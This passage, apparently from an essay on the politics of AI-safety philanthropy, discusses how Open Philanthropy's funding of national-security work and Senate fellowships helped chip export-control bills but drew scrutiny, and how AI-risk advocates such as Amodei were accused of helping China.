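Funding research on national security might have given the donors allies who would defend them. It did help the chip policies. Ten weeks after the memo circulated, Senate leaders still agreed to put the chip bills in the defence package. Republicans who favoured controls on China had their own reasons to support the bills, whether or not they liked the donors.

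People who warned about AI were accused of helping China even if they had a hawkish record on chips. Amodei is among the best-known supporters of keeping chips from China, yet he became the campaign's main target. The Pentagon, which security think tanks most want to advise, supplied the campaign's slogan. If a hawkish record could protect anyone from the accusation, it should have protected him. But Anthropic had other disputes with the administration, so we can't tell from his case how officials would have treated a safety advocate with the same views and fewer such conflicts.

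Security work also gave critics more to find. Most of the Washington institutions in Politico's first story appeared in it because Open Philanthropy had paid them to advise on security and technology, and Horizon's director had come from CSET. A donor that funded only technical research at universities would have given reporters few Senate fellows to write about. But the fellowships placed people in offices that were writing AI policy, and a donor who wanted that influence could hardly have avoided the scrutiny.
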